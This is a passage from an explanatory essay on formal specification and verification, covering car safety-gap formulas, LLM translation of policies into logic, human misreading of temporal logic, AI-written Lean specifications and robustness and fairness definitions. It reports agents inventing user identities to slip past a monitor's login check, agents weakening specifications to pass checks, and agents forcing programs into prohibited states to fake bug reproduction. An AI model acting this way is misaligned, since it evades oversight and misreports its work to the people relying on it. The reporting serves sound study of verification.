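Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car stops well short of where the front car stops. But for the first second or so after the front car begins to brake, the rear car is faster and gets about 2.4 metres closer. If the gap was smaller than that, the cars collide. The original proof didn't cover this case because it assumed that the rear car's braking was weaker than the front car's. Koopman and colleagues noticed the problem while modelling the cars'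 movements, and added a term to the formula.

Koopman and colleagues' broader objection is that a car can't determine the right numbers. Braking depends on tyres, ice, slopes, bends and worn brakes. It also depends on whether the driver in front has fitted better brakes and how strong her leg is. The researchers calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 metres per second under a range of conditions. The gap was 1.4 metres if the rear car had excellent brakes and the front car could hardly slow down. It was 727 metres if the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip.

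Nobody would want to ride in a car that always allowed for the worst case, because it would stay 727 metres behind the vehicle ahead even on a dry summer day. But Koopman and colleagues write that using a "worst case" that holds only most of the time "simply buries the problem". They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. A separate part of the system estimates which region the car is in. It might switch to a very cautious region when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow.

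This separates the proof from the guesswork, so engineers can work on improving the guesses. But each proof holds only if the car has chosen the right region, and on a road with patches of ice, that choice is the dangerous part.

The industry responded with a standard, IEEE 2846. Weast, one of the three critics, spent more than two years chairing the group that wrote it, according to a June 2022 status report from IEEE (2022), the engineering body that publishes the standard. For a given set of scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts allowing for someone jumping sideways into the road at any moment with allowing only for what experience suggests is "reasonably foreseeable". The standard takes the second approach, which reintroduces the word "reasonable" in the standard itself.

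Engineers still have to find the values. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits on how other road users behave. A later guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose and check values. In 2025 IEEE amended the standard to cover lane changes and more types of road user. This process is slow, and it will never prove which distance is right. But experts can debate the assumptions openly and revise them when they turn out to be wrong, which seems a better way to settle what is reasonable than leaving it to the programmer who writes the braking code.

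### Company policies for AI agents

Companies want their AI agents to follow company policy, but translating each policy into formal rules by hand would take a long time. Language models can do some of this work. Amazon Web Services sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses a language model to turn a policy document into logical rules and then checks a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon tells customers to review and test the rules before using them.

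A simple policy shows why they should. Suppose a company's handbook has the sentence "Full-time staff may take parental leave after a year." A natural translation is

if FullTime(*x*) and Months(*x*) ≥ 12, then Eligible(*x*).

Whoever wrote the sentence probably meant that part-time staff may not take this leave. The formula doesn't exclude them, so if the chatbot promises leave to a part-time employee, the checker will find no contradiction. Changing "if" to "if and only if" would exclude part-time staff, but it would also exclude anyone who qualifies under a different policy, such as a new employee whose contract promises leave from the first day. The sentence doesn't show which version is right, so someone who knows the company has to decide.

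A translation can also be grammatical and simply wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for AI agents. One of their examples is that an agent must authenticate itself before it reads data. Suppose a model translates this into temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time, as

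always (if Read, then eventually Authenticate).

This formula is well formed and uses the right terms, but it means that whenever the agent reads data, it authenticates itself *then or later*. An agent that reads the whole database and logs in afterwards satisfies it. A verifier could prove that the agent always obeys the formula, and the company would wrongly believe its data was protected.

Such errors were common in the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. Leading models wrote well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often failed to capture the intended rule. In one test, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

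GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would fail today. The survey also gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. The difference between errors of grammar and errors of meaning is more lasting, because a program can check grammar instantly, while the researchers needed a reference answer for each problem to check meaning. A company formalising its policy for the first time doesn't have one. Some tools prompt the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, which reduces errors, but Dantas and colleagues found no study that got the rate of wrong meanings below 10% for open-ended tasks.

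### Rules that leave something out

Even careful experts find it hard to write down everything a simple rule requires. In *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, Marron (2026) builds up a specification for a function that an AI agent could use to make payments from someone's bank account:

1. The function takes an amount, a payer and a payee. Nothing stops the agent from sending everything the payer has.
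2. The amount must be more than zero and at most $100. This catches typing errors and negative payments, but the same limit applies to everyone.
3. The user sets her own limit, and the function may access only the payer's account.
4. The agent may exceed the limit if a tamper-proof log shows that the user approved this amount for this payee.

The final condition on the amount is roughly

amount > 0, and (amount ≤ limit, or the log contains an approval for this payee and amount).

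Marron notes that the rule is still incomplete. After the agent makes an approved payment, the approval remains in the log, so the agent can pay the same bill again.

A rule can also be correct for each action and still fail for the task as a whole. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others, such as inventing user identities to get past a login check. The company wants the agent to serve the customer without breaking the rules, and a list of forbidden actions covers only part of that.

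Another system did better by steering the agent to a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. However, the compliance figures measure adherence to formal rules that somebody had already written.

### What a formal language can't express

Sometimes people know exactly what they mean, but the formal language can't express it. One way to prevent Marron's double payment is to require that the agent never make more payments than the user has approved. Checking this rule means comparing two counts, and Marron points out that classical temporal logics can't do that when the counts may grow without limit. His own language can, because it lets engineers write ordinary functions over the log.

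Similar gaps exist in TLA+, a popular language for describing how a system changes from one state to the next. After Boris Cherny reported in September 2026 that Claude had used it to find bugs, some people hoped that formal methods would solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) calls this hope nonsense, although he teaches TLA+ and has promoted it for years.

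TLA+ works well for properties that every possible run of a system must have, such as "two crossing traffic lights are never green at once". Wayne lists several kinds of property that don't fit this form.

Some properties require only that something be *possible*. A game designer who wants to prove that players can win needs to show just one winning run, even if most runs end in defeat. Many rules written for people are like this. "Customers must always be able to cancel" means that from any point in the process, some series of steps leads to cancellation, whether or not the customer takes them.

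Another kind of rule compares runs with each other. In Wayne's example, a phone in energy-saving mode must never use more power than it would in normal mode for the same actions. Only a pair of runs that differ just in the mode can violate this rule. Many security rules have this form, as do some rules against discrimination, which compare how a system treats two people who differ only in, say, their sex. Statistical requirements, such as a limit on the response time for 95% of requests, also concern many runs together.

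These are limits of one language, and other formal languages can express some of the properties. But in any formal language, people must first be able to state the property precisely. As Wayne puts it, anyone who can't formalise the human notion of a bird can't prove that an app recognises birds. Terms from rules written for people, such as "undue hardship" and "reasonable care", are even harder to formalise.

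Engineers can work around some of the gaps in TLA+. To compare two runs, they can describe a larger system that contains two copies of the original and state a property of the pair. The rule about energy-saving mode becomes a rule about two imaginary phones that receive the same button presses. The product manager who asked for the rule probably wouldn't recognize it in this form, though a specialist would.

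## Checking that a formal statement means what was intended

The product manager who can't recognise her own rule once it is about two imaginary phones needs another way to check that the formula is right. She could study the formula herself, ask an expert or an AI, or look at which behaviour it allows in particular cases. Experiments suggest that people, even after training, are poor at judging whether a formula says what was intended, and much better at judging particular cases.

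### Reading a specification

Supporters of formal methods often say that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, found that none had tested it on people, and ran such a test themselves.

Most of the 62 participants were members of the public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. They looked at maps of a capture-the-flag game in which a blue robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Each map came with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), which sets conditions on measurable quantities over stretches of time. The participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win.

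A simple specification might be:

always, from step 0 to step 30, the nearest red robot is more than one square away; and

eventually, by step 30, the flag is home.

Without the first line, many permitted plans would still win, but others would take the robot straight into a red one, and a single losing plan makes the specification invalid.

Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it would lose. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

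People approved specifications too readily. They were usually right about the valid ones, but they also usually approved the ones that let the robot lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits an accident.

Some questions showed the formula, some a line-by-line English translation, and others a decision tree. People preferred the English but did no better with it, so the symbols can't have been the only difficulty. A fluent explanation from a current AI might help more than these literal translations, but it could also contain mistakes.

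Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28), and the experts were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. However, the study included only 13 experts, and Siu and colleagues point out that such experts rarely check specifications by hand in their daily work.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve results by making people work harder. In their game, the blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red robot. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group simply answered. Two other groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software also rejected any route that broke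 the specification.

The control group scored 62%, and the groups that drew routes scored 66% and 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would have scored 50%. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

The exercise may have failed because three winning routes are easy to find even when a losing one exists. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A verifier's search is similar, since it has to rule out every bad plan the specification allows.

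Both experiments used an artificial game, and most participants were new to the logic. Professional reviewers would have more practice, better tools and more to lose. But they would also face much longer specifications than those in the two studies, the longest of which had 97 symbols.

### What experts get wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied people who should have found it easier to check what a formal statement means. Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL) for verification. It describes what happens from one step to the next, without measuring time. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed.

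The participants were students on a university logic course and 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked in formal methods. They translated short formulas, mostly about three coloured lights, into English, and English sentences into formulas. The researchers got 15% of the translations into English and 28% of the translations into formulas wrong. For two groups of students, the corresponding figures were about 23% and 47%.

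Many of the mistakes would be serious in a safety rule. The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer wants a train's engine to be off whenever a door is open, and writes

if DoorOpen, then not EngineOn.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a condition on the system's state applies only to the first moment unless it is preceded by a temporal operator such as "always". If a safety rule for a train omits "always", a train that follows the rule at the depot satisfies the formula even if it breaks the rule after leaving.

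Students also often misunderstood "until". In LTL, "Off until Confirmed" means that the pump stays off up to the moment a nurse confirms the dose, and that the nurse eventually does so. About half the students in one survey, and 9 of 11 in another, missed the second part.

A third formula requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. A light that never comes on satisfies this formula, but several people read it as "red blinks forever".

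In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report five later surveys. Three covered a version of the logic for processes that end, and one of those three went to people at a specialist symposium on that version. The participants also had to say whether a formula allowed a particular sequence of events.

| Wrong answers | Judging a sequence | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
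|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about such logics, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium attendees and colleagues | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Engineering students before any lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Same engineering course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups didn't all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The results don't show that the students knew more than the specialists, who answered fewer questions, in some cases in a 15-minute slot at the conference. Only 11 of the 24 specialists said they knew this version of the logic well. The pattern within each row is more informative, because every group was best at judging a particular sequence and worst at writing a formula.

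### Testing a specification

People are better at judging particular cases than general statements, so it makes sense to test a specification the way programmers test a program. The tester checks that it accepts outputs she knows are right and rejects outputs she knows are wrong.

Four candidate specifications for the sorting routine can be compared on the input 3, 1, 3. The first requires only that the output be in ascending order. The second also requires the output to be as long as the input. The third requires ascending order and exactly the same numbers as the input, though each may appear a different number of times. The fourth requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input in ascending order.

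| Output | Ascending | Same length | Same numbers | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 (right) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| nothing | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 0, 0, 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3 | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 1, 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The final row matters because a tester who tried only the three wrong outputs above it might think that combining the second and third specifications would be enough. The right output matters too, because it can reveal a specification that is too strict. For example, a specification that required each number to be *larger* than the one before would reject 1, 3, 3.

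Testers can also produce wrong outputs automatically by making mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small change, such as a deleted line or "less than" in place of "at most". If a mutant still satisfies the specification, either the change is harmless or the specification is missing a requirement, and a person has to decide which. Suppose the change affects only how a sorting routine orders equal items. This makes no difference for a list of numbers, but in a list of payments sorted by date it could reorder two payments made on the same day. The bank may care about that order even if nobody had thought to specify it.

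A program's past bugs serve the same purpose and are more realistic. This is why DeepMind put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code to see whether its specification would catch them.

Examples also help people choose between formulas they can't read. Recall the company whose agent must authenticate itself before it reads data. One candidate rule is "always (if Read, then eventually Authenticate)", and another is "(not Read) until Authenticate". A tool could show a manager two days in the agent's life:

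- The agent reads the database and then logs in. The first rule allows this and the second forbids it. The manager says it is unacceptable.
- The agent does nothing all day. The first rule allows this, and the second forbids it because "until" requires a login at some point. The manager says it is fine.

Both rules are wrong, and she found this out without learning any logic. The engineer can fix the second by adding "or the agent never reads anything".

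*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes one such tool, STL Debugger, which generates examples of the behaviour a formula allows so that the formula's writer can compare them with what she meant. The people who used it to formalise dangerous driving situations found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Siu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers examples next to the specification. Hurley and colleagues suggest using software to look for edge cases in which the behaviour obeys the rule but may violate its purpose.

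An AI could search for programs that satisfy the specification but seem harmful, and a person could decide whether they are. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of labour in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, for marking mathematical answers that are too hard for people to check in full. AI critics look for specific errors, and people rule only on disputed claims, such as whether a counterexample works.

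Marro and colleagues say of their own method that surviving criticism doesn't show that something is right, even though an upheld criticism shows that it is wrong. A critic might be too weak to find the fault, or might keep quiet about it. Testing a specification therefore can't rule out faults, which is the same weakness that made people want proofs of programs. However, a specification is usually far shorter than the program it describes, and people can keep adding tests for it for years.

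### How well AI writes specifications

If AI is to write most specifications, someone has to measure how often it gets them right. Two widely used Lean benchmarks measure this in different ways.

*VERINA* (2025) has 189 programming tasks and uses tests like those in the sorting table. A typical task has five right outputs and twelve wrong ones. *CLEVER* (2025) has 161 tasks and is stricter. The model has to *prove* that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, and its program has to satisfy the hidden specification instead of the model's own. A model that misreads the task therefore can't pass by writing the same mistake into both its specification and its program and then proving that they agree.

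A proof of equivalence covers every input, so it is stronger than a handful of tests, but only the hidden specification counts as correct. Ordinary language often has more than one reasonable reading. If a task asks for the largest number in a list, one person might rule out empty lists and another might return zero for them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI agents to audit all 161 CLEVER tasks and found mismatches between defensible readings like these. A model that fails such a task may still have understood the English.

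*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) asked AI agents to write formal specifications for programming competition problems, then ran the specifications on test cases. The open-weight models' specifications passed every test on only 21.5% to 25.5% of problems. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote wrong specifications for 187 suitable problems that it also tried to solve with a program. It solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. So in most of these cases it could solve the problem but couldn't say formally what counted as a solution.

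People have this trouble too, for example when they try to write down the rules of a familiar card game. GPT-5.3-Codex is several releases behind OpenAI's best models, so its failure rate is probably out of date. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes good code also writes good specifications.

Measurement of whether specifications match what was intended is still patchy. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) ran four agents based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on the VERINA and CLEVER benchmarks, for a total of 1,400 attempts. It recorded whether Lean accepted each specification as well formed and how closely the specification's logical parts matched a reference. It could run behavioural tests only on VERINA, because the CLEVER runs lacked test data in the right format.

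### Weakening a specification to pass a check

An AI under pressure to get a result may also make the specification easier to satisfy. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system whose AI agents write TLA+ specifications of existing software and use them to find bugs. Each specification has a model of what the software does and a list of properties that should always hold (invariants).

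To check the model against the software, Specula records real runs of the program and tests whether the model allows them. If it doesn't, an agent has to repair the model. Agents often did this by removing restrictions. For example, a model of an election among computers might let every computer vote for any candidate at any time. The model would then allow all the recorded elections, but it would also allow elections that break the program's own rules.

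One example comes from Kudu, a database in which several computers keep copies of the same log and followers must accept new entries from a leader. An agent's repaired model let each message overwrite the end of a follower's log. Suppose the log has five entries, all meant to be permanent, and an old message arrives late with only the first three. The model would cut the log back to three entries and lose the other two. The right repair was to remove entries only when they conflict with the message.

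Cheng and colleagues test whether the model is too strict by checking that it allows every recorded run, and whether it is too loose by checking that it never reaches a state that breaks an invariant. The careless repair failed the second test because two computers could end up with different final entries. These checks are similar to VERINA's use of right and wrong outputs, except that the right ones come from the software.

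This works only if the invariants are right. Specula's agents infer them from code, comments, bug reports and documents, and must cite evidence for each. They had to revise invariants in 36 of the 48 systems they examined. In MongoDB, another database, the developers had deliberately made writing faster by weakening the textbook rule that an entry becomes final only once it is safely on disk. Only the project's history showed that this was a decision and not a bug.

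In another system, an agent assumed that two network gateways should never both be on standby. The rule needed four corrections to allow for all the legitimate exceptions, such as the moment when one gateway hands over to the other.

Specula found 249 bugs. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of them, and developers have so far confirmed 68. On a benchmark of TLA+ models, Specula's models got perfect scores on five systems with handwritten invariants, while the same AI without Specula's checks scored 81%.

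The number of false bugs depended heavily on the AI model. Specula reported none with Claude Opus 4.8, but with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 reached the stage at which an agent has to reproduce the problem in the real program. In six of those cases, the agent appeared to reproduce the bug only by forcing the program into an illegal state, which its instructions prohibited. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the invariants may still omit properties a system should have. Evidence from the code and its history can show what the developers intended, but not requirements they overlooked.

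### The statement of a theorem

Mathematics ought to be the easiest place to check that a formal statement is right, because mathematicians already define their terms exactly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, shows in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that it can still go wrong. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem as

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

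This looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero and *n* is 3, both sides are zero. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice. If someone correctly excluded zero but accidentally restricted the theorem to exponents divisible by four, the result would be true and fairly easy to prove, even with the methods Fermat had. The kernel would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would see that almost all of the theorem was missing.

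Reading a formal statement can be a big job. Lean's main library doesn't yet define everything used in modern mathematics, so people have to add the missing definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the library. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its formal statement means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them.

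He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a definition had accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would probably have been false, and no proof would exist. But this argument doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad, because putting groups on the list that don't belong there would make "every finite simple group is on the list" easier to prove.

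Sometimes the mismatch is obvious once somebody looks. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining statements are wrong. He objects that people hear "checked in Lean" and assume somebody has compared the statements, when in many cases nobody has done so systematically.

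### The Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may follow a different argument from the one people read. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in a finite time. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that in places it doesn't check the argument in OpenAI's paper.

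They begin with a school-level example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The polynomial *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote an incorrect proof of this, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it.

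When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it keeps revising its code until the code proves the theorem, and nothing in that process tests whether the reasoning stays the same. If the written proof is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to succeed. The result is useful for finding out whether the theorem is true, but useless, and possibly misleading, for finding out whether the written proof is sound.

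The discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes paper are subtler. One lemma concerns the solution of a simpler equation with a given input *F*. According to the paper, the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives limits the size of the solution and its first *m* derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*, so it proves less.

This happens because the two proofs add up different series. Both split *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* in two dimensions. Using *m* + 4 derivatives, the part of *F* at frequency *k* shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + |*k*|)^(*m*+4). Taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies this by at most about (1 + |*k*|)^*m*, and solving the equation costs one more factor of 1 + |*k*|. What remains is

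(1 + |*k*|)^(*m* + 1 − (*m* + 4)) = 1/(1 + |*k*|)³.

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the terms decay like the frequency to an inverse power greater than two, so an inverse third power is enough. The Lean proof uses an inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. The paper's claim therefore looks right, but the support for it comes from this calculation, because Lean checked a weaker statement.

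Another example is a bound on how pressure and flow interact, which is part of a proof that two solutions must be the same. The Lean code reaches a different bound from the one in the written proof, by a different route, and the two are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues stress that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they want mathematicians to review it as they would any other paper.

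OpenAI describes its code as formalising the "results" in the paper. If "results" means only the main theorem, and not the steps used to prove it, the discrepancies wouldn't contradict that description. But a lemma is also a result, and mathematicians often reuse lemmas in later work. Anyone who cites the paper's version of the lemma can't rely on the cited Lean theorem to support it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible in general, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem. As with the halting problem, particular cases may still be manageable, including those in their own paper. They asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the two passages, got an answer in about three minutes each time, and then checked by hand, which was slower. They had told the model what they suspected, so this doesn't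 show how many discrepancies it would find unprompted.

They reject having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English, since somebody would then have to check that translation. A more modest approach would be to link each lemma in a paper to a named theorem in the code and compare the statements one at a time. This applies Buzzard's test to the steps of the proof as well as its conclusion.

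Benjamin Friedman, another mathematician, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. That is a reasonable standard for mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true, but a patient with an insulin pump may be content to know that the pump is safe.

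Her engineer has to be more careful about the written argument. Suppose an AI produces a safety report and a formal proof for the pump. According to a passing remark in the report, the dosing rule tolerates sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL, but the proof assumes errors of at most 15. Both reach the same conclusion about the present sensor, which is never wrong by more than 15. Next year the engineer relies on the report's figure of 20 and fits a cheaper sensor whose errors can exceed 15, which the proof doesn't cover.

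## Disagreement over which formal definition is right

Experts have written several formal definitions of "robust" and several of "harm", so a system can provably meet one definition of robustness and provably fail another. People working on an insulin pump would all agree that it should be robust and shouldn't harm the patient, but that doesn't settle which definitions to use. A sensor error of 15 mg/dL, by contrast, means the same thing to all of them.

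Developers can sometimes avoid the argument by proving the stronger formula, or both. When no realistic system can satisfy both, somebody has to choose between them.

### Four definitions of robustness

A network is robust, roughly speaking, if a small change to its input doesn't change its output much. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four ways of making this exact. All four cover every input *x* within a distance ε of some original input *x*₀, such as every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. They differ in what has to be true of those inputs:

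| Definition | Requirement for every nearby input |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label still gets the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct label's score stays above a fixed threshold |
| Standard robustness | The scores move by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The scores move by at most *L* times the distance between the inputs |

Suppose a network takes one number *x*, computes the score 10*x*, and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. If the original input is 1 and can change by up to 0.5, the score stays between 5 and 15. The answer never flips, so the network has classification robustness. But the score can move by 5, so the network fails standard robustness with a limit of 1 on the change in score.

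Now suppose the score is *x*, and the original input of 0.1 can change by up to 0.2. The score stays between −0.1 and 0.3. It moves by at most 0.2, well within the limit of 1, so the network passes standard robustness. It fails classification robustness because the answer can flip from "yes" to "no".

Casadio and colleagues give a more realistic example, a badly written digit that a network reads as a 7 with only 51% confidence. If a slight change to the image raises the confidence to 91%, the label stays the same, so classification robustness is satisfied, but the change exceeds a standard robustness limit of, say, ten percentage points. If a slight change lowers the confidence to 49%, the label flips to 9, which violates classification robustness but stays within the standard limit. Casadio and colleagues think the standard definition is right in both cases, because a network should stay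 unsure about a digit that is hard to read.

They recommend avoiding both kinds of classification robustness, partly because these definitions can impose contradictory requirements. Suppose two training images are 0.3 apart, one labelled 7 and the other 9, and ε is 0.2. An image halfway between them is within 0.2 of each, so the network would have to classify it as both a 7 and a 9. The definitions also mix robustness with accuracy, since a network that consistently gives the same wrong answer fails them.

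But a network that ignores its input and always gives the same scores satisfies standard robustness, even with δ set to zero, and it is as useless as the sorting routine that returned the empty list. If a car brakes when its network reads "stop", its passengers' safety depends on whether the label changes, even if the scores barely move. A network that recommends an insulin dose outputs a number rather than a label, so a limit on how far the output moves makes more sense. The right definition seems to depend on what the rest of the system does with the output.

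### One network, three results

Some of these definitions are stronger than others. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = ε*L*, because scores that move by at most *L* times the distance between inputs move by at most ε*L* when that distance is at most ε. The reverse isn't true. A score that jumps by 0.9 when the input changes by 0.01, and then stays flat, satisfies a standard limit of δ = 1 but breaks a Lipschitz limit of *L* = 2, which would allow it to move by only 0.02.

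Strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and the threshold is above one half. With a threshold of 0.4, the correct label could pass with a score of 0.45 while a wrong label scored higher, at 0.5.

Casadio and colleagues trained four small networks to recognise items of clothing, one in the ordinary way and three with a particular definition in mind. They then used Marabou, a program that verifies networks, to find the share of 200 test images for which each definition held:

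| Definition checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The maker of the network in the last column could truthfully report that it had verified robustness for 100% of the images, for 34% or for none, depending on the definition. The 100% is partly due to a generous limit. Scores could range from −100 to 100, and the standard definition let them move by up to 10, while the Lipschitz definition let them move by at most 1 even at the full distance of 0.1. The zeros may be partly due to the tools of the time, since Casadio and colleagues say verifiers such as Marabou couldn't yet handle Lipschitz robustness. These were tiny networks from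 2021, so the percentages don't matter much now, but the disagreement between the rows is a matter of logic and would remain with bigger networks.

Training for Lipschitz robustness, the strongest definition, also gave the best results on the weaker ones, which is an argument for using it. But Casadio and colleagues rate it the hardest to interpret. It might require, for example, that a list of probabilities move by no more than twice the distance between two pictures, and it's hard to say what that means. A reviewer who has to approve the specification might reasonably prefer a weaker definition that she understands.

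A Lipschitz limit can, however, produce a number that is easy to understand. In the yes-or-no network, the answer can't flip until the score has moved all the way to zero. If the score moves by at most *L* times the change in the input, the answer is safe for any change smaller than

|score| / *L*.

For the score 10*x* at *x* = 1, this radius is 10/10 = 1. For the score *x* at *x* = 0.1, it is 0.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to provide such radii, calls a classifier certifiable if a program can return a radius above zero for each input. It also notes that every classifier is robust at a radius of zero, so calling a network "robust" without giving a radius is meaningless. It adds that researchers in different fields don't use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" consistently.

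Even careful researchers may define one property and check another. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) defines Lipschitz robustness for a network that steers a drone, but one of its tests uses a weaker property that is effectively standard robustness. Because of limitations in the verifier, Marabou, the test also covers only the regions around the training points. The paper explains both restrictions, but someone told only that the network passed a robustness check wouldn't know about them.

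ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to select, apply and manage these methods, and it distinguishes several kinds of property, including stability (whether the answer stays the same over a range of inputs) and sensitivity (how much the output varies). Developers still have to choose the property, the range of inputs and the limits that suit their application. Two companies can therefore follow the standard and prove different things, so a buyer who receives a certificate also has to ask exactly what was proved.

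### Fairness

A developer who can't decide between two definitions of robustness can try to satisfy both. With fairness, arithmetic often rules this out.

Some American courts use programs to predict which defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that one such program, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. About 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received that rating went on to reoffend.

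Alexandra Chouldechova explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how both sides could have their numbers right. She used an identity that connects four quantities:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that will reoffend.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who won't reoffend but get a flag anyway.

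The identity is

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

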